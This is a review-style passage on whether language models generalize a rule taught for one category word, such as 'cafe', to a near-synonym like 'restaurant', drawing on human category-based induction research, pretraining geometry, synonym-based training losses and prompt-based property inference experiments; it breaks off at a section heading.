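# Whether a language model extends a rule taught for one category word to a near-synonym

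## The question and three possible explanations

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Users often need to teach it something new, such as a local rule or a company's policy, and must choose how to word the lesson. Suppose they teach it that every cafe in a certain town must post its hygiene rating at the door, then ask about a restaurant in the same town. Nobody has told the model how cafes relate to restaurants. It may apply the rule to the restaurant always, sometimes or never.

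In this example, "cafe" is the taught word and "restaurant" is the test word. They are near-synonyms, which means their meanings overlap enough that one can often, but not always, replace the other. Transfer means applying a rule to a test word when the lesson mentioned only the taught word. It is fairly easy to measure whether transfer happens, but harder to determine why, because a model could reach the same answer about the restaurant in quite different ways.

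### Words inside a model, and ways to teach it

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, rather than as individual letters. A program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and gives each one a number from a fixed list. A common word is often a single token, while a rare one may take several. The string of letters or tokens that names a thing is called its surface form. In surface form, "cafe" is no closer to "restaurant" than to "hammer", but it may well be closer to "cafeteria" if the tokenizer splits that word after "cafe".

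The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model encodes a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, which form the word's representation at that layer. Researchers usually compare two representations, u and v, by their cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of their lengths as vectors.

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

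The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A high cosine means that two words have similar representations, but it doesn't show in what respect they are similar. For example, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, reports cosines with "vehicle" for word vectors built from the language model ALBERT. "Headlight", which is not a vehicle, has a cosine of 0.82, higher than the vehicles "sled" (0.70) and "hot-air balloon" (0.59).

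Researchers can look inside a model more precisely with linear probes and interchange interventions. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict one piece of information from a representation, such as whether the word names a place that serves food. A successful probe shows that the representation contains the information, but the model may not use it. An interchange intervention tests whether the model uses it. The researcher copies part of the representation of one input into that of another and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

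The simplest way to teach the rule is in-context learning, which means stating the rule in the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the question. This doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, so the rule has an effect only while it is in the prompt. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a small set of examples, such as a few hundred questions and answers about cafes, and each example shifts the weights slightly towards the desired answer. Weight editing aims to change a single fact. A procedure picks out weights that seem to matter for what the model outputs about cafes and computes a change to them that produces the new answer.

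Transfer is more likely with some of these methods than with others. When the rule is in the prompt, "cafe" and "restaurant" appear in the same text, and the model can relate them while it computes its answer. After fine-tuning or editing, the rule is no longer in the prompt. It can affect answers about restaurants only through weights that the model uses for both words or, if the model writes out its reasoning first, when the model recalls the cafe rule in that reasoning.

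### How "cafe" relates to "restaurant"

WordNet, a hand-built database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, lists "cafe" and "restaurant" in different sets. The set for "cafe", which the University of Hamburg reproduces as *Synset omw.02935658-n*, also includes "coffeehouse", "coffee shop" and "coffee bar", all defined as "a small restaurant where drinks and snacks are sold". The set for "restaurant" includes "eatery" and "eating house", as ConceptNet's *en restaurant (n, artifact)* shows. So in WordNet "restaurant" is the hypernym, or broader category word, and "cafe" is one of its hyponyms, or narrower words, along with "bistro" and "diner".

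Usage is messier. A University of Colorado inventory of word senses lists three main ones for "cafe": a small casual restaurant, a small nightclub and a cup of coffee. Someone who suggests "a cafe rather than a restaurant" is treating the two as sister categories, different kinds of place under a broader heading, the way robins and sparrows are both birds. Even where two words do mean nearly the same thing, only one may fit a given sentence. For example, "cafe" sounds odd for a place that serves a five-course dinner with a wine list. *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes, 2025) argues that when software swaps words in a text, the closest synonym in a thesaurus can be the wrong choice for the context.

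Near-synonyms also differ from associates, which are words that appear around the same topics but don't name the same sort of thing. Merriam-Webster's *Related Words for cafe* lists "restaurant" and "bistro" with "coffee", "croissant" and "courtyard". The dictionary compiles its *Related Words for coffeehouse* automatically by finding words that appear in related contexts in published text, and the list includes both "barista" and "barbershop". Language models learn from the same kind of evidence, which can group even opposites together. Vladika and colleagues had the model RoBERTa suggest substitutes for a blanked-out word while it could see the original sentence, and it produced antonyms often enough that they added a filter based on WordNet.

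If a cafe is a kind of restaurant, a rule that holds for every restaurant must also hold for every cafe. Psychologists call this property inheritance. Extending a rule from cafes to restaurants in general is a generalization that doesn't follow logically, and how reasonable it is depends on the rule.

The hygiene rule probably should carry over from cafes to restaurants. A town that makes cafes post their ratings presumably does so because they serve food to the public, and restaurants do that too. But a model that extended the rule "cafes in this town have no table service" to restaurants would be making a mistake, or at least a poor guess, because ordering at the counter is part of what sets many cafes apart from other restaurants. A model that transfers both rules equally is therefore arguably doing worse than one that transfers only the first. Applying a rule about restaurants to cafes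 can also go wrong, because people often state rules loosely. "Restaurants have table service" is generally true but still fails for many cafes.

### What people do

Psychologists have studied this kind of inference, called category-based induction, for half a century. In the study that began this research, Rips (1975), *Inductive judgments about natural categories*, people learned that one species had an unknown disease and estimated how many members of other species had it too. In *Properties of inductive reasoning*, a review of the field's first 25 years, Heit (2000) reports that people generalized more readily from rabbits to dogs than from rabbits to bears. Generalization was stronger when the two species were similar and when the first species was typical of its category. For example, people drew stronger conclusions about other birds from a blue jay than from a goose. The typicality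 of the target species made no difference.

Osherson, Smith and colleagues (1990), in *Category-based induction*, turned such findings into a model. People judge the step from robins to sparrows stronger than the step from robins to geese, and the model derives this from two quantities:

strength = α × similarity + (1 − α) × coverage

Similarity is the likeness between the starting category and the target. Coverage is the likeness between the starting category and the members of the smallest category that includes both, which for robins and geese is birds. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. When the target is the broader category, coverage depends on how typical the starting category is of the target. This is why a fact about robins supports a conclusion about all birds better than a fact about penguins does, in an example from Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), *Inductive reasoning in humans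 and large language models*. Likewise, people should extend a fact about cafes to restaurants more readily the more they see a cafe as a typical restaurant.

Human judgments are asymmetric even between sister categories, where neither includes the other. For example, the argument from robins to geese seems stronger than the argument from geese to robins. So an asymmetry between "cafe" and "restaurant" in a language model would by itself be weak evidence that the model encodes one as a kind of the other.

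People are not fully reliable at inheritance, even though logic settles the matter. In experiments that Steven Sloman published in 1998, people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, while agreeing that both are birds. They also rated the inference from animals to mammals higher than the one from animals to reptiles, though both are certain. Heit notes that the error disappears when the experimenter states the inclusion, for example by reminding people that all sparrows are animals. Nobody supplies that reminder in the cafe case, so a model that fails to extend a restaurant rule to cafes may still have the relation available but not use it, much as people do.

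The most useful human result for the two rules about cafes is that the kind of similarity that matters depends on the property being generalized. In *Similarity and Property Effects in Inductive Reasoning*, Heit and Rubinstein (1994) gave people facts about one animal and asked about another. People generalized anatomical facts, such as having a liver with two chambers, more from chickens to hawks than from tigers to hawks. They generalized behavioral facts, such as preferring to feed at night, more from tigers to hawks, because both hunt. A single score for how alike two animals are cannot produce both results. Heit describes a similar finding by Brian Ross and Gregory Murphy, in which people generalized biochemical properties from a bagel to other breads, but generalized properties related to how people use a food from a bagel to other breakfast foods.

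Many experiments with language models use a nonce (invented) property, such as "is daxable", so that the model can't already know the answer. But "daxable" doesn't indicate whether the property concerns anatomy, diet or price, so an experiment that uses it can't show whether the model adjusts its idea of similarity to the rule. Heit and Rubinstein's properties, which concern livers and feeding times, are a compromise, because they state new facts of a recognizable kind.

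Nearly all of these experiments pair sister categories, or a category with its own members. Most of the work on near-synonyms comes from researchers who study children. In *Inductive generalization with familiar categories*, Godwin and Fisher (2015) point out that most adults who are told that alligator embryos lack sex chromosomes conclude the same about crocodiles. They wanted to know how a shared name helps a small child make such an inference. On one account, the child takes the shared name as a sign that two things belong to the same kind. On a rival account, the name is one more perceived feature, like color, and two things with the same name seem more alike. The results for the youngest children fit the rival account better. Hearing two objects both called "brown" affected the inferences of three-year-olds, but hearing two objects both called "bird" did not.

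Using different names adds another complication. Matlen, Fisher and Godwin object in *Children's Inductive Inference with Synonymous Labels* that earlier experiments with synonyms did not separate similarity of meaning from how often the words occur together. In *The influence of label co-occurrence and semantic similarity on children's inductive generalization* (2015), they report that preschoolers generalize more readily between words that adults use together when talking to children, such as "bunny" and "rabbit", than between words that adults seldom pair, such as "lamb" and "sheep". A child who succeeds with "bunny" and "rabbit" may know that they are the same animal, or the first word may merely bring the second to mind.

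### String, association or concept

The same doubt arises for language models, in three versions.

Under the string explanation, the model ties the rule to the letters or tokens of the taught word, whatever the rule is about. A model taught a rule about "cafe" would apply it to "cafe" and perhaps to "cafeteria", if the two words share a token. It would not apply the rule to "restaurant", and it might not even apply it to "coffee shop", which WordNet lists as a synonym of "cafe".

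Under the association explanation, the model extends the rule from "cafe" to other words it meets in similar contexts, roughly in proportion to how similar their representations are. It would extend the rule strongly to "restaurant", and might do the same for "coffee" and "barista", even though neither is a business that could post a hygiene rating. The distinctive prediction is that this pattern stays the same from rule to rule. If the model extends the hygiene rule to "restaurant", it should also extend the rule that there is no table service, and about as strongly.

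The concept explanation is that the model attaches the rule to a category it represents, and that the rule extends to other words for that category when it concerns something they have in common. A rule about hygiene ratings taught for "cafe" should then extend to "restaurant", "diner" and "eatery", but a rule about table service should not. Neither rule should extend to "coffee", even if its representation is close to that of "cafe". Heit and Rubinstein found a similar pattern in people.

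Near-synonyms nearly always share contexts as well as meaning, so a single success with "restaurant" fits association and concept equally well. A failure is ambiguous too, because the model may have learned the rule only for the exact string, or it may represent categories but treat a cafe as a separate kind of place. The explanations can also overlap. A model could work mostly by association and still have something like a category that decides the outcome for certain rules, and it might behave differently when the rule is in the prompt than after fine-tuning.

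### Relative transfer

Raw scores on the test word can mislead. Suppose that after fine-tuning, half of a model's answers state that restaurants must post their ratings. The model may have given that answer nearly as often before fine-tuning, or the training may have made it more likely to answer yes to any question, including questions about garages. A fair measure has to subtract both effects and then compare the remainder with how well the model learned the rule for the word it was trained on.

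For any word w, let the rise Δ(w) be the share of answers that follow the rule after teaching, minus the share before. Relative transfer is then

R = [Δ(test word) − Δ(control word)] / [Δ(taught word) − Δ(control word)]

where the control word is unrelated to the taught word. To take invented numbers, say the lesson lifts rule-following from 10% to 90% for "cafe", from 10% to 50% for "restaurant" and from 10% to 20% for "garage". The rises are 80, 40 and 10 points, and R is 30/70, or about 0.43. A value of 1 means that the test word gained as much from the lesson as the taught word did, and 0 means that it gained no more than the garage. R can fall below zero, for instance if the model takes a rule stated only for cafes as a hint that restaurants are exempt.

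R is unstable if the model barely learned the rule for "cafe", because the denominator is then close to zero. If the model already applied the rule to restaurants, there is little room for a rise, and R will understate the transfer. A nonce property avoids this second problem but has the drawback already mentioned. The two directions also need separate figures, since extending a rule from cafes to restaurants is a guess, while applying a restaurant rule to cafes is inheritance from the broader category.

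Even a clean R of 0.43 isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct. It is more informative to keep the taught word the same, replace the rule with one about a different feature of cafes, and measure how R changes.

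## How pretraining makes two words alike inside a model

A lesson about cafes can change a model's answers about restaurants only if the model already treats the two words alike in some respect. Most of that likeness comes from pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. The model can learn the likeness even if the text never states that a cafe is a kind of restaurant.

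### From shared contexts to similar vectors

Suppose the training text contains "We had lunch at a small cafe". From the words before "cafe", the model computes a vector h. It also has an output vector u for every token on its list, and it gives token w the probability

p(w | context) = exp(u_w · h) / Σ_v exp(u_v · h)

where the sum runs over all tokens v. A training step then changes the weights to make "cafe" more probable after this context. It moves the output vector of "cafe" slightly towards h and moves the vectors of all other tokens slightly away, each in proportion to the probability the model had given that token. "Restaurant" was a likely guess, so it moves away more than most. This one sentence therefore pushes the two words apart.

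Other sentences undo the push. "Restaurant" also follows "We had lunch at a small", and whenever it does, its vector moves towards nearly the same h. Dividing one word's probability by the other's shows where this process leads, because the sum over all tokens cancels:

log [p(cafe | context) / p(restaurant | context)] = (u_cafe − u_restaurant) · h

If "restaurant" were exactly five times as common as "cafe" after every context, the left side would be constant, and the difference between the two vectors would not distinguish one context from another. In real text the ratio varies, with "cafe" relatively more common after "an espresso at the" and "restaurant" after "a Michelin-starred". The model learns these differences during training, so two words get similar output vectors to the extent that they fit the same contexts.

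When "cafe" is in the input, the model also has to predict the words that follow, such as "serves", "opens" or "menu". Much the same words follow "restaurant". If the model gives the two words similar representations, it can use the same weights for both sets of predictions. But a model with enough capacity could instead store separate predictions for each word.

Pretraining also makes some words alike that aren't synonyms. "Cheap" and "expensive" both fit after "The hotel was", which helps explain why RoBERTa suggested antonyms as substitutes.

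### What word co-occurrence alone predicts

There is no complete mathematical theory of how current language models arrive at their representations, but there is one for word2vec, a simpler method that learns a single vector per word from which words appear near one another. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, use it to explain why word vectors reflect hierarchies such as "owl", "bird" and "animal". They begin with a score for every pair of words i and j:

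M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)]

Here P_ij is the probability that the two words appear in the same short stretch of text, and P_i and P_j are the probabilities of each word on its own. The score is zero if the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they appear together more often. In the idealized case, the dot product of two word2vec vectors equals the pair's score.

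Nava and Wyart then assume that the score depends only on how many steps separate the two words in WordNet's hypernym tree, and that it falls with each step. This is roughly true on average. They fit the curve 1.967 · e^(−1.235d) for words d steps apart, so each extra step multiplies the expected score by about 0.29. For regular trees with two branches at each point, they prove that this assumption determines the directions along which the vectors vary and the order of those directions. The main direction reflects only how general a word is. In a small tree of organisms, the next one separates animals from plants, and the two after that separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

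The prediction held for both word2vec and the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 small trees under each suitable WordNet word and compared the main directions of the real vectors with the predicted directions. The match was much better than when they shuffled the words.

This weakens one argument for the concept explanation. Kiho Park and colleagues found that in a language model the step from "animal" to "bird" is nearly at right angles to the vector for "animal". They thought this was useful because it would let the model change the kind of animal without changing whether the thing is an animal. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same angle in vectors they built from the fitted curve alone. A tree structure in a model's vectors can therefore arise from word statistics, so it doesn't by itself show that the model uses categories.

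Their theory is less helpful for "cafe", however, because it leaves out words with several senses and treats any pair's departure from the average curve as noise. "Cafe" and "coffee" are far apart in WordNet, because one names a place and the other a drink, but they often appear together. The association explanation depends on this kind of departure.

### Grouping invented words by their properties

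We can't tell from real text whether shared properties alone are enough to group two words, because "cafe" and "restaurant" also appear side by side, and some texts state how they relate. Theory suggests that shared properties should be enough. In 2019 Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli worked out mathematically how a deep linear network, a simplified neural network with several layers, learns which items have which properties. Items in the same narrow category end up with more similar representations than items that share only a broad one, and the network learns broad distinctions before fine ones.

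Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, tested this in real language models with invented words. They arranged eight invented entities in a three-level tree, with two halves of four entities, each made up of two pairs. Every branching point had two invented properties, which all the entities below it shared. Two entities in the same pair (siblings) therefore shared all six of their properties, entities from different pairs in the same half shared four, and entities from different halves shared two. The training text never named a category and only stated facts such as "bisder gruffles deakly", in 30 sentence patterns.

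The team mixed these facts into the continued pretraining of two families of open models, Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (1 and 7 billion). For 5,000 training steps, four of the 32 sequences in every batch, or about 2–4% of the tokens, came from the invented world. Each sequence about shared properties covered all eight entities in random order, so siblings should not have appeared closer together than other entities. Unlike "bunny" and "rabbit", two siblings were linked only because the same statements were true of both.

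One entity also had an extra "probe" property, which the training text never mentioned for its sibling. Each of the six entities outside the pair had a control property of its own. After training, the researchers gave the model the sibling's name and measured how probable it found the probe compared with the controls:

induction advantage = (1/|F|) Σ_f [log p(P | f(E)) − (1/|C|) Σ_i log p(C_i | f(E))]

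E is the sibling, f(E) is a sentence opening that contains the sibling's name, F is the set of 12 test patterns, P is the probe, and C is the set of six control properties. An advantage of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) would mean the probe was about twice as probable as a typical control. This measure compares several properties for one word, whereas relative transfer compares one rule across several words.

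In both Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, the probe was most probable for the entity it was taught for. It was less probable for the sibling, but still clearly more probable than the control properties. Removing the shared properties from the training text eliminated the sibling's advantage.

These results are hard to explain by spelling alone. No two entity names ended in the same token, 10 of the 12 test patterns were absent from training, and each of the three runs used a new set of invented words. The model extended a property taught under one name to another only when other facts linked the two names.

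The models' representations changed in the same way. The more specific the category that two entities shared, the higher their cosine similarity became. A clustering procedure recovered the whole tree from a middle layer of OLMo 2 1B and almost all of it from Pythia 160M, but failed on both models before they had learned the facts. The procedure always produces a balanced binary tree, so it recovered only which entities belonged together.

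The experiment doesn't distinguish association from concept, because siblings shared contexts as well as properties. The invented properties also have the same drawback as "daxable". The siblings were more alike than cafes and restaurants are, since every fact about one except the probe was also true of the other. In the training text, they were almost perfect synonyms.

### What made the grouping stronger or weaker

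The induction advantage generally grew with the amount of ordinary text a model had trained on before training on the invented facts, so more pretraining generally helped a model generalize over entities it had never encountered. Sobotka and colleagues compared starting points from the beginning of pretraining to its end, using the same learning rate throughout.

Model size had the opposite effect. When models of different sizes trained on the same invented facts, the larger ones generalized less to the sibling. The researchers suspect that a large model memorizes each fact so quickly that it gains little from grouping the entities. The larger Pythia models did memorize faster and develop the advantage more slowly, which supports this explanation. But each model kept the learning rate of its original training run, so size may not have been the only difference. The largest model also had just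 7 billion parameters, and developers normally give larger models more data. Today's much larger models may still generalize well from "cafe" to "restaurant", since they have seen both words an enormous number of times in training.

Once the invented facts stopped appearing in the training text, the models lost both the facts and the generalization within a few hundred steps. When the researchers instead regrouped the same names into a conflicting tree, the models gradually lost the old grouping and learned the new one less well than models that had never learned the old one.

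A prompt could change the grouping without training. In another experiment, the researchers taught Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B only the shared properties and supplied the probe and control properties in the prompt. The models extended the probe to the sibling, so a grouping stored in the weights can guide how a model extends a property that appears only in the prompt. The researchers then wrote prompts whose facts grouped the entities differently from the weights. As the researchers repeated these facts, the models came to follow the prompt's grouping. If a town's regulations put cafes and restaurants in different licensing classes, quoting them in the prompt might likewise stop a rule about cafes from spreading to restaurants.

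It is unclear how far these results apply to ordinary pretraining. The tree was small and had no exceptions, whereas real categories overlap, and the property determines which category matters. The invented facts also appeared in every batch, far more regularly than a rare fact would in real text. The team chose this schedule because models with sparser exposure didn't learn even the facts they were taught. In a check with much larger batches, where the invented text made up only about 0.1% of the tokens, the sibling still had an advantage over the controls, but the advantage took longer to appear.

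### Earlier tests with artificial synonyms

Researchers had already invented synonyms for small networks trained from scratch. In *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues trained three kinds of network to carry out instructions on strings of letters, such as "repeat A B C", which should give "A B C A B C". They then added a second name for four of the instructions. In one condition, the new name replaced the old one in half of its uses, so both appeared in the same kinds of context. In the other, the new name appeared only in the simplest commands, in 0.1% of the training examples. They tested whether a network gave the same output when they swapped one name for the other.

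| Network | Same output, equal contexts | Same output, restricted contexts | Same output when at least one was wrong, restricted contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 80% | 60% | 14% |
| Convolutional | 95% | 58% | 9% |
| Transformer | 98% | 90% | 34% |

The transformer, the type of network that most language models use, seems to do well even with restricted contexts. But two outputs can agree simply because both are correct, which a network could achieve by learning each name separately. A network that treats two names as one should also make the same mistakes with both, and the last column shows that the transformer did so only about a third of the time. Hupkes and colleagues conclude that none of the networks treated the names as true synonyms.

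The results also give a reason not to rely on cosines. In the recurrent network, the average cosine distance between the two names (one minus their cosine similarity) was about the same with equal contexts (0.36) as with restricted ones (0.33), but agreement between the outputs fell from 80% to 60%.

A later experiment, in *Anchor Function* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to transfer of a rule. A small transformer reads a list of numbers, some of which are instructions for changing another number. Two instructions in a row apply one after the other. The network never trained on instructions 4 and 9 together, and it did poorly on that pair even with more examples of other pairs. The researchers then added instruction 3, which had the same effect as 9, and included examples that combined 3 with 4. Given enough data, the network could then combine 4 with 9 as well. It had apparently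 learned something about 3 and applied it to 9, although nothing stated that the two were equivalent.

The new examples also gave the network more practice at combining 4 with different instructions, which alone could explain the result. The comparison runs had more data but no new kinds of pair, so they don't rule this out. Adding an instruction with a different effect from 9 would have been a better control.

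### Rewarding any synonym of the next word

In the experiments so far, similarity between words is a by-product of training. Three papers from 2026 describe attempts to train for it directly. Their premise is that ordinary next-word training counts a good synonym as an error. If the next word in the text is "mom" and the model favors "mother", the training step makes "mother" less probable.

Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, replaced the single correct word T with a set T* of acceptable nouns, either synonyms or hypernyms, and rewarded the average of their log-probabilities. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, added the probabilities together before taking the logarithm, and extended the method to verbs and adjectives:

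average version: loss = −(1/|T*|) Σ_t log p(t | context)

summed version: loss = −log Σ_t p(t | context)

Suppose a model gives "cafe" a probability of 40% and "restaurant" 1%. The average version gives a loss of 2.76, mostly because "restaurant" is so improbable. The summed version gives only 0.89, because it depends only on their combined probability of 41%. A training step on the summed version raises each synonym in proportion to the probability it already has, so it mainly raises "cafe". Rewarding any synonym therefore doesn't necessarily teach the model to treat them all alike.

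The gains from the average version are hard to judge. Iyer and colleagues' results table doesn't fully support their claim that their models beat ordinary training on all seven benchmarks. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, an ordinary model scored highest (87.2%, against 85.5% for the best concept-trained model). On hate speech the best scores were equal. They also tried 32 combinations of concept method and training data against only a handful of baselines, which makes it more likely that a concept model would score highest by chance. Some of the "synonyms" were also loose. The paper's example for "cake" is "pie" and "cookie", which are sister categories.

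The summed version has better controls. Zhang and colleagues gave nine models of 1 to 8 billion parameters a short period of extra training, then compared the models' similarity scores for pairs of sentences with human ratings. In one set of runs, the correlation (multiplied by 100) was between 0.45 and 4.3 points higher than after the same amount of ordinary training. Replacing the synonyms with random sets of words lowered the correlation, so the meanings mattered. The models trained on synonyms became slightly worse at predicting text overall. When the researchers gave every version further training designed for comparing sentences, the differences almost disappeared, even for models that had trained on random sets.

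Zheng and Shani (2026), in *Conceptizer*, go further by using a fixed list of 9,061 concepts, each a group of words that can replace one another in some contexts. For example, "safety", "protection" and "security" share a concept. The method divides each token's probability equally among the concepts it belongs to and then compares the model's probability for each concept, p(c), with a target q(c) based on synonyms that fit the sentence:

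concept loss = −Σ_c q(c) log p(c)

The total loss also includes the ordinary next-word loss and a term that keeps the model close to its original behavior elsewhere. In the paper's example, the next word is "safety", and a judge model has rejected "security" as a substitute in that sentence. The concept loss still makes "security" slightly more probable at first, because the two words belong to the same concept. Under this method, training on one word therefore spreads to another to a limited extent.

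After Llama 1B was trained with fitting synonyms, the typical combined probability it gave such synonyms in new text was 0.46%, compared with 0.22% after ordinary further training. Training with mismatched synonyms also raised this probability, to 0.31%, so part of the gain did not depend on meaning. Scores on science questions were 0.5 to 1.9 points higher than after ordinary training across the nine models Zheng and Shani tested. Overall prediction was again somewhat worse.

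None of the main experiments in these papers teaches a model a rule about one word and then tests whether the model applies it to another. They show that training can make synonyms more probable as the next word and sometimes make representations match human judgments better. A model could improve in both ways and still not apply a cafe's hygiene rule to a restaurant. It could also apply too many rules, including the one about table service. Iyer et al. and Zhang et al. both warn that concept training may make categories too broad.

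## When the rule is stated in the prompt

When the rule is in the prompt, a model can compare the taught word with the test word as it works out its answer. An example is the prompt "In Ashby, cafes must post their hygiene rating at the door. Rosa's is a restaurant in Ashby. Must Rosa's post its rating?" In most language models, a token's representation cannot draw on later tokens, so the representation of "cafes" cannot include information from "restaurant". The comparison has to happen later in the prompt, through a mechanism called attention. At every layer, attention weights each earlier token by how well its representation matches a query computed from the current token, then adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the current one. The representation of "restaurant" can therefore take in information about cafes and the rule, and the last token of the prompt, from which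 the model predicts its answer, can take in the result.

A model that writes out its reasoning can also state how the two words are related, for example "A cafe is a kind of restaurant, and hygiene ratings are about food". It can then use that sentence when generating every later token, so it might reach a sensible answer even if its representations of "cafe" and "restaurant" had little in common.

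The right answer isn't obvious. A lawyer might say that a rule naming only cafes doesn't cover restaurants, but someone guessing whether Ashby also makes restaurants post their ratings might well say yes. Tests of category-based induction measure that kind of guess, while tests based on laws and contracts measure how a model interprets the wording, so a model could extend the rule much more in the first kind of test than in the second.

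Researchers often read the answer from the model's probabilities instead of collecting many replies:

P_rel(yes) = p(yes) / [p(yes) + p(no)]

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without the rule in the prompt P_rel is 0.30 for a cafe, 0.30 for a restaurant and 0.10 for a garage, and that with it P_rel is 0.98, 0.70 and 0.15. The rises are 0.68, 0.40 and 0.05, so relative transfer is (0.40 − 0.05)/(0.68 − 0.05), or about 0.56.

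### Tests on earlier models

Han and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the kind of problem that psychologists give to people. They wrote 792 pairs of arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles. Each argument extended an unnamed "property P" from one or more categories to another, and the task was to pick the stronger argument in each pair. The pairs covered 11 patterns known from research on people, and 110 people judged a sample of the pairs for comparison.

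Like people, GPT-4 preferred arguments between similar categories, arguments from typical members and arguments with narrower conclusions in all three domains. GPT-3.5 showed none of these preferences reliably, and often seemed to react to the order of the two arguments in the prompt. In an earlier study, the team had shown GPT-3.5 each pair in both orders and found effects of similarity and typicality. The effect of order may therefore have hidden relevant knowledge in the model.

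GPT-4 differed from people when an argument included an odd extra example. People tend to find the inference from flies to bees weaker if orangutans have the property too, presumably because it then no longer looks like a property of insects. GPT-4 preferred the version with the extra example in all three domains, and its written reasoning often relied on the idea that more examples make a conclusion stronger. A similar difference could appear with a rule about "cafes and garages". Mentioning garages suggests that the rule isn't about food, which should make a reader less sure that it extends to restaurants.

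Han and colleagues removed near-duplicates when they chose their categories, so they probably would not have included a pair as close as "cafe" and "restaurant". "Property P" also has the same weakness as "daxable", since it doesn't indicate which similarities matter.

A model can also get the right answer by relying on a cue unrelated to the rule. In *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024) gave 12 open models statements such as "A wug is a beaver. A dax is a gorilla." The models then had to attribute a flat tail to the wug. The prompt contained up to six solved examples, in which the right answer was always the first creature or always the second. From these, a model could learn to extend the properties of known animals to new names, or it could learn to pick a position. To distinguish the two, the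 researchers tested each model on problems where the right answer was in the same position as in the examples and on problems where it was in the other position.

The examples helped models complete a sentence about the wug's tail, but when asked which of the two creatures had a flat tail, many models chose by position instead. Misra and colleagues tested eight models without instruction tuning (training to follow instructions), each with and without instructions in the prompt. In nine of these 16 cases, relying on position badly hurt performance. Four instruction-tuned models scored above chance on both versions of the task, but one of them, OLMo 7B, tended to choose the creature mentioned first even when the examples favored the second. A test with cafes and restaurants should therefore vary which word comes first, especially if the prompt includes examples.

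### Category membership against similarity

Rodriguez and colleagues come closest to asking why a model extends a rule in the prompt to another word. They told the model to answer yes or no to "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" and repeated the question with many other nouns. They wanted to learn whether a model answers yes because a robin is a kind of bird or because robins and birds are similar. People's judgments depend on similarity even when logic alone determines the answer, so models' judgments might too.

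The dataset had 4,032 noun pairs covering 44 categories, such as "vehicle", "dessert" and "garden tool". In 2,016 of the pairs, one noun named a category and the other a member. The rest paired each category with as many non-members as it had members. Half of these non-members were the most similar that could be found, and half were the least similar, so similarity and membership sometimes conflicted.

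The team built the set twice, with different measures of similarity. One, word-sense similarity, uses vectors based on the contexts in which words appear in text. Each sense has its own vector, so "bat" the animal is separate from "bat" the sports equipment. The other, SPoSE, uses vectors fitted to predict which of three objects people chose as the odd one out. SPoSE is therefore closer to what the objects themselves have in common, including how they look.

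The models were instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Llama 3 (8 billion). The main score, taxonomic sensitivity, is the share of pairs for which the model favored "yes" for the member and "no" for the non-member. Guessing would give 0.5. The four models scored 0.84 to 0.90 on the word-sense set and 0.79 to 0.85 on the SPoSE set. Both sets had the same members, so the lower scores must come from the non-members, which suggests that those in the SPoSE set were easier to mistake for members.

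Two checks suggest that the models were doing the task. Replacing "are daxable" with "have feps" in half of the prompts hardly changed the scores. When the question asked about a different property from the one in the rule, as in "birds are daxable" followed by a question about whether robins have feps, the models favored "no" in 83% to 98% of cases.

The probability of a yes answer also rose with a noun's similarity to the category, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.42 for word-sense similarity and 0.59 to 0.68 for SPoSE similarity. These figures are hard to interpret because a model that used only membership would also produce a positive correlation, since the least similar nouns, such as "ham" for garden tools, are all non-members. The SPoSE measure also contains some information about membership, because a category's vector is the average of its members' vectors. Among members alone, the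 models were still more likely, on average, to answer yes for the more similar nouns, which is better evidence that similarity had an effect.

The paper's examples from the largest model, Gemma 2 9B, show both influences. Similarity is measured using SPoSE for the garden tools and word senses for the sea animals.

| Rule about | Question about | Member? | Similarity | P_rel(yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
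| Garden tools | Shovel | Yes | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Garden tools | Hose | Yes | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Garden tools | Spear | No | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Garden tools | Ham | No | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Sea animals | Whale | Yes | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Sea animals | Coral | Yes | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Sea animals | Aquarium | No | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Sea animals | Rack | No | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The model favored yes more strongly for the hose than for the spear, and more for coral than for the aquarium, which is the opposite of what similarity alone would predict. Membership alone would predict an equally strong preference for the hose and the shovel. The aquarium is especially relevant to the association explanation, which predicts that a rule will spread to associates, because an aquarium is associated with sea animals much as a barista is with cafes. The rule spread less to the aquarium than to coral, a member of the category that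 is less similar to it. These examples are only illustrations. Across the whole set, the average for members was mostly above 0.5, whether or not they were similar to the category. The average for similar non-members was seldom above 0.5, except for Llama 3 on the SPoSE set.

"Restaurant" and "cafe" would fall in the same group as "garden tool" and "shovel", where membership and similarity both predict a yes. It would be more useful to ask about a drive-through, which is an unusual restaurant, and a catering company, which resembles a restaurant but isn't one.

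### Copying one answer's ingredients into another prompt

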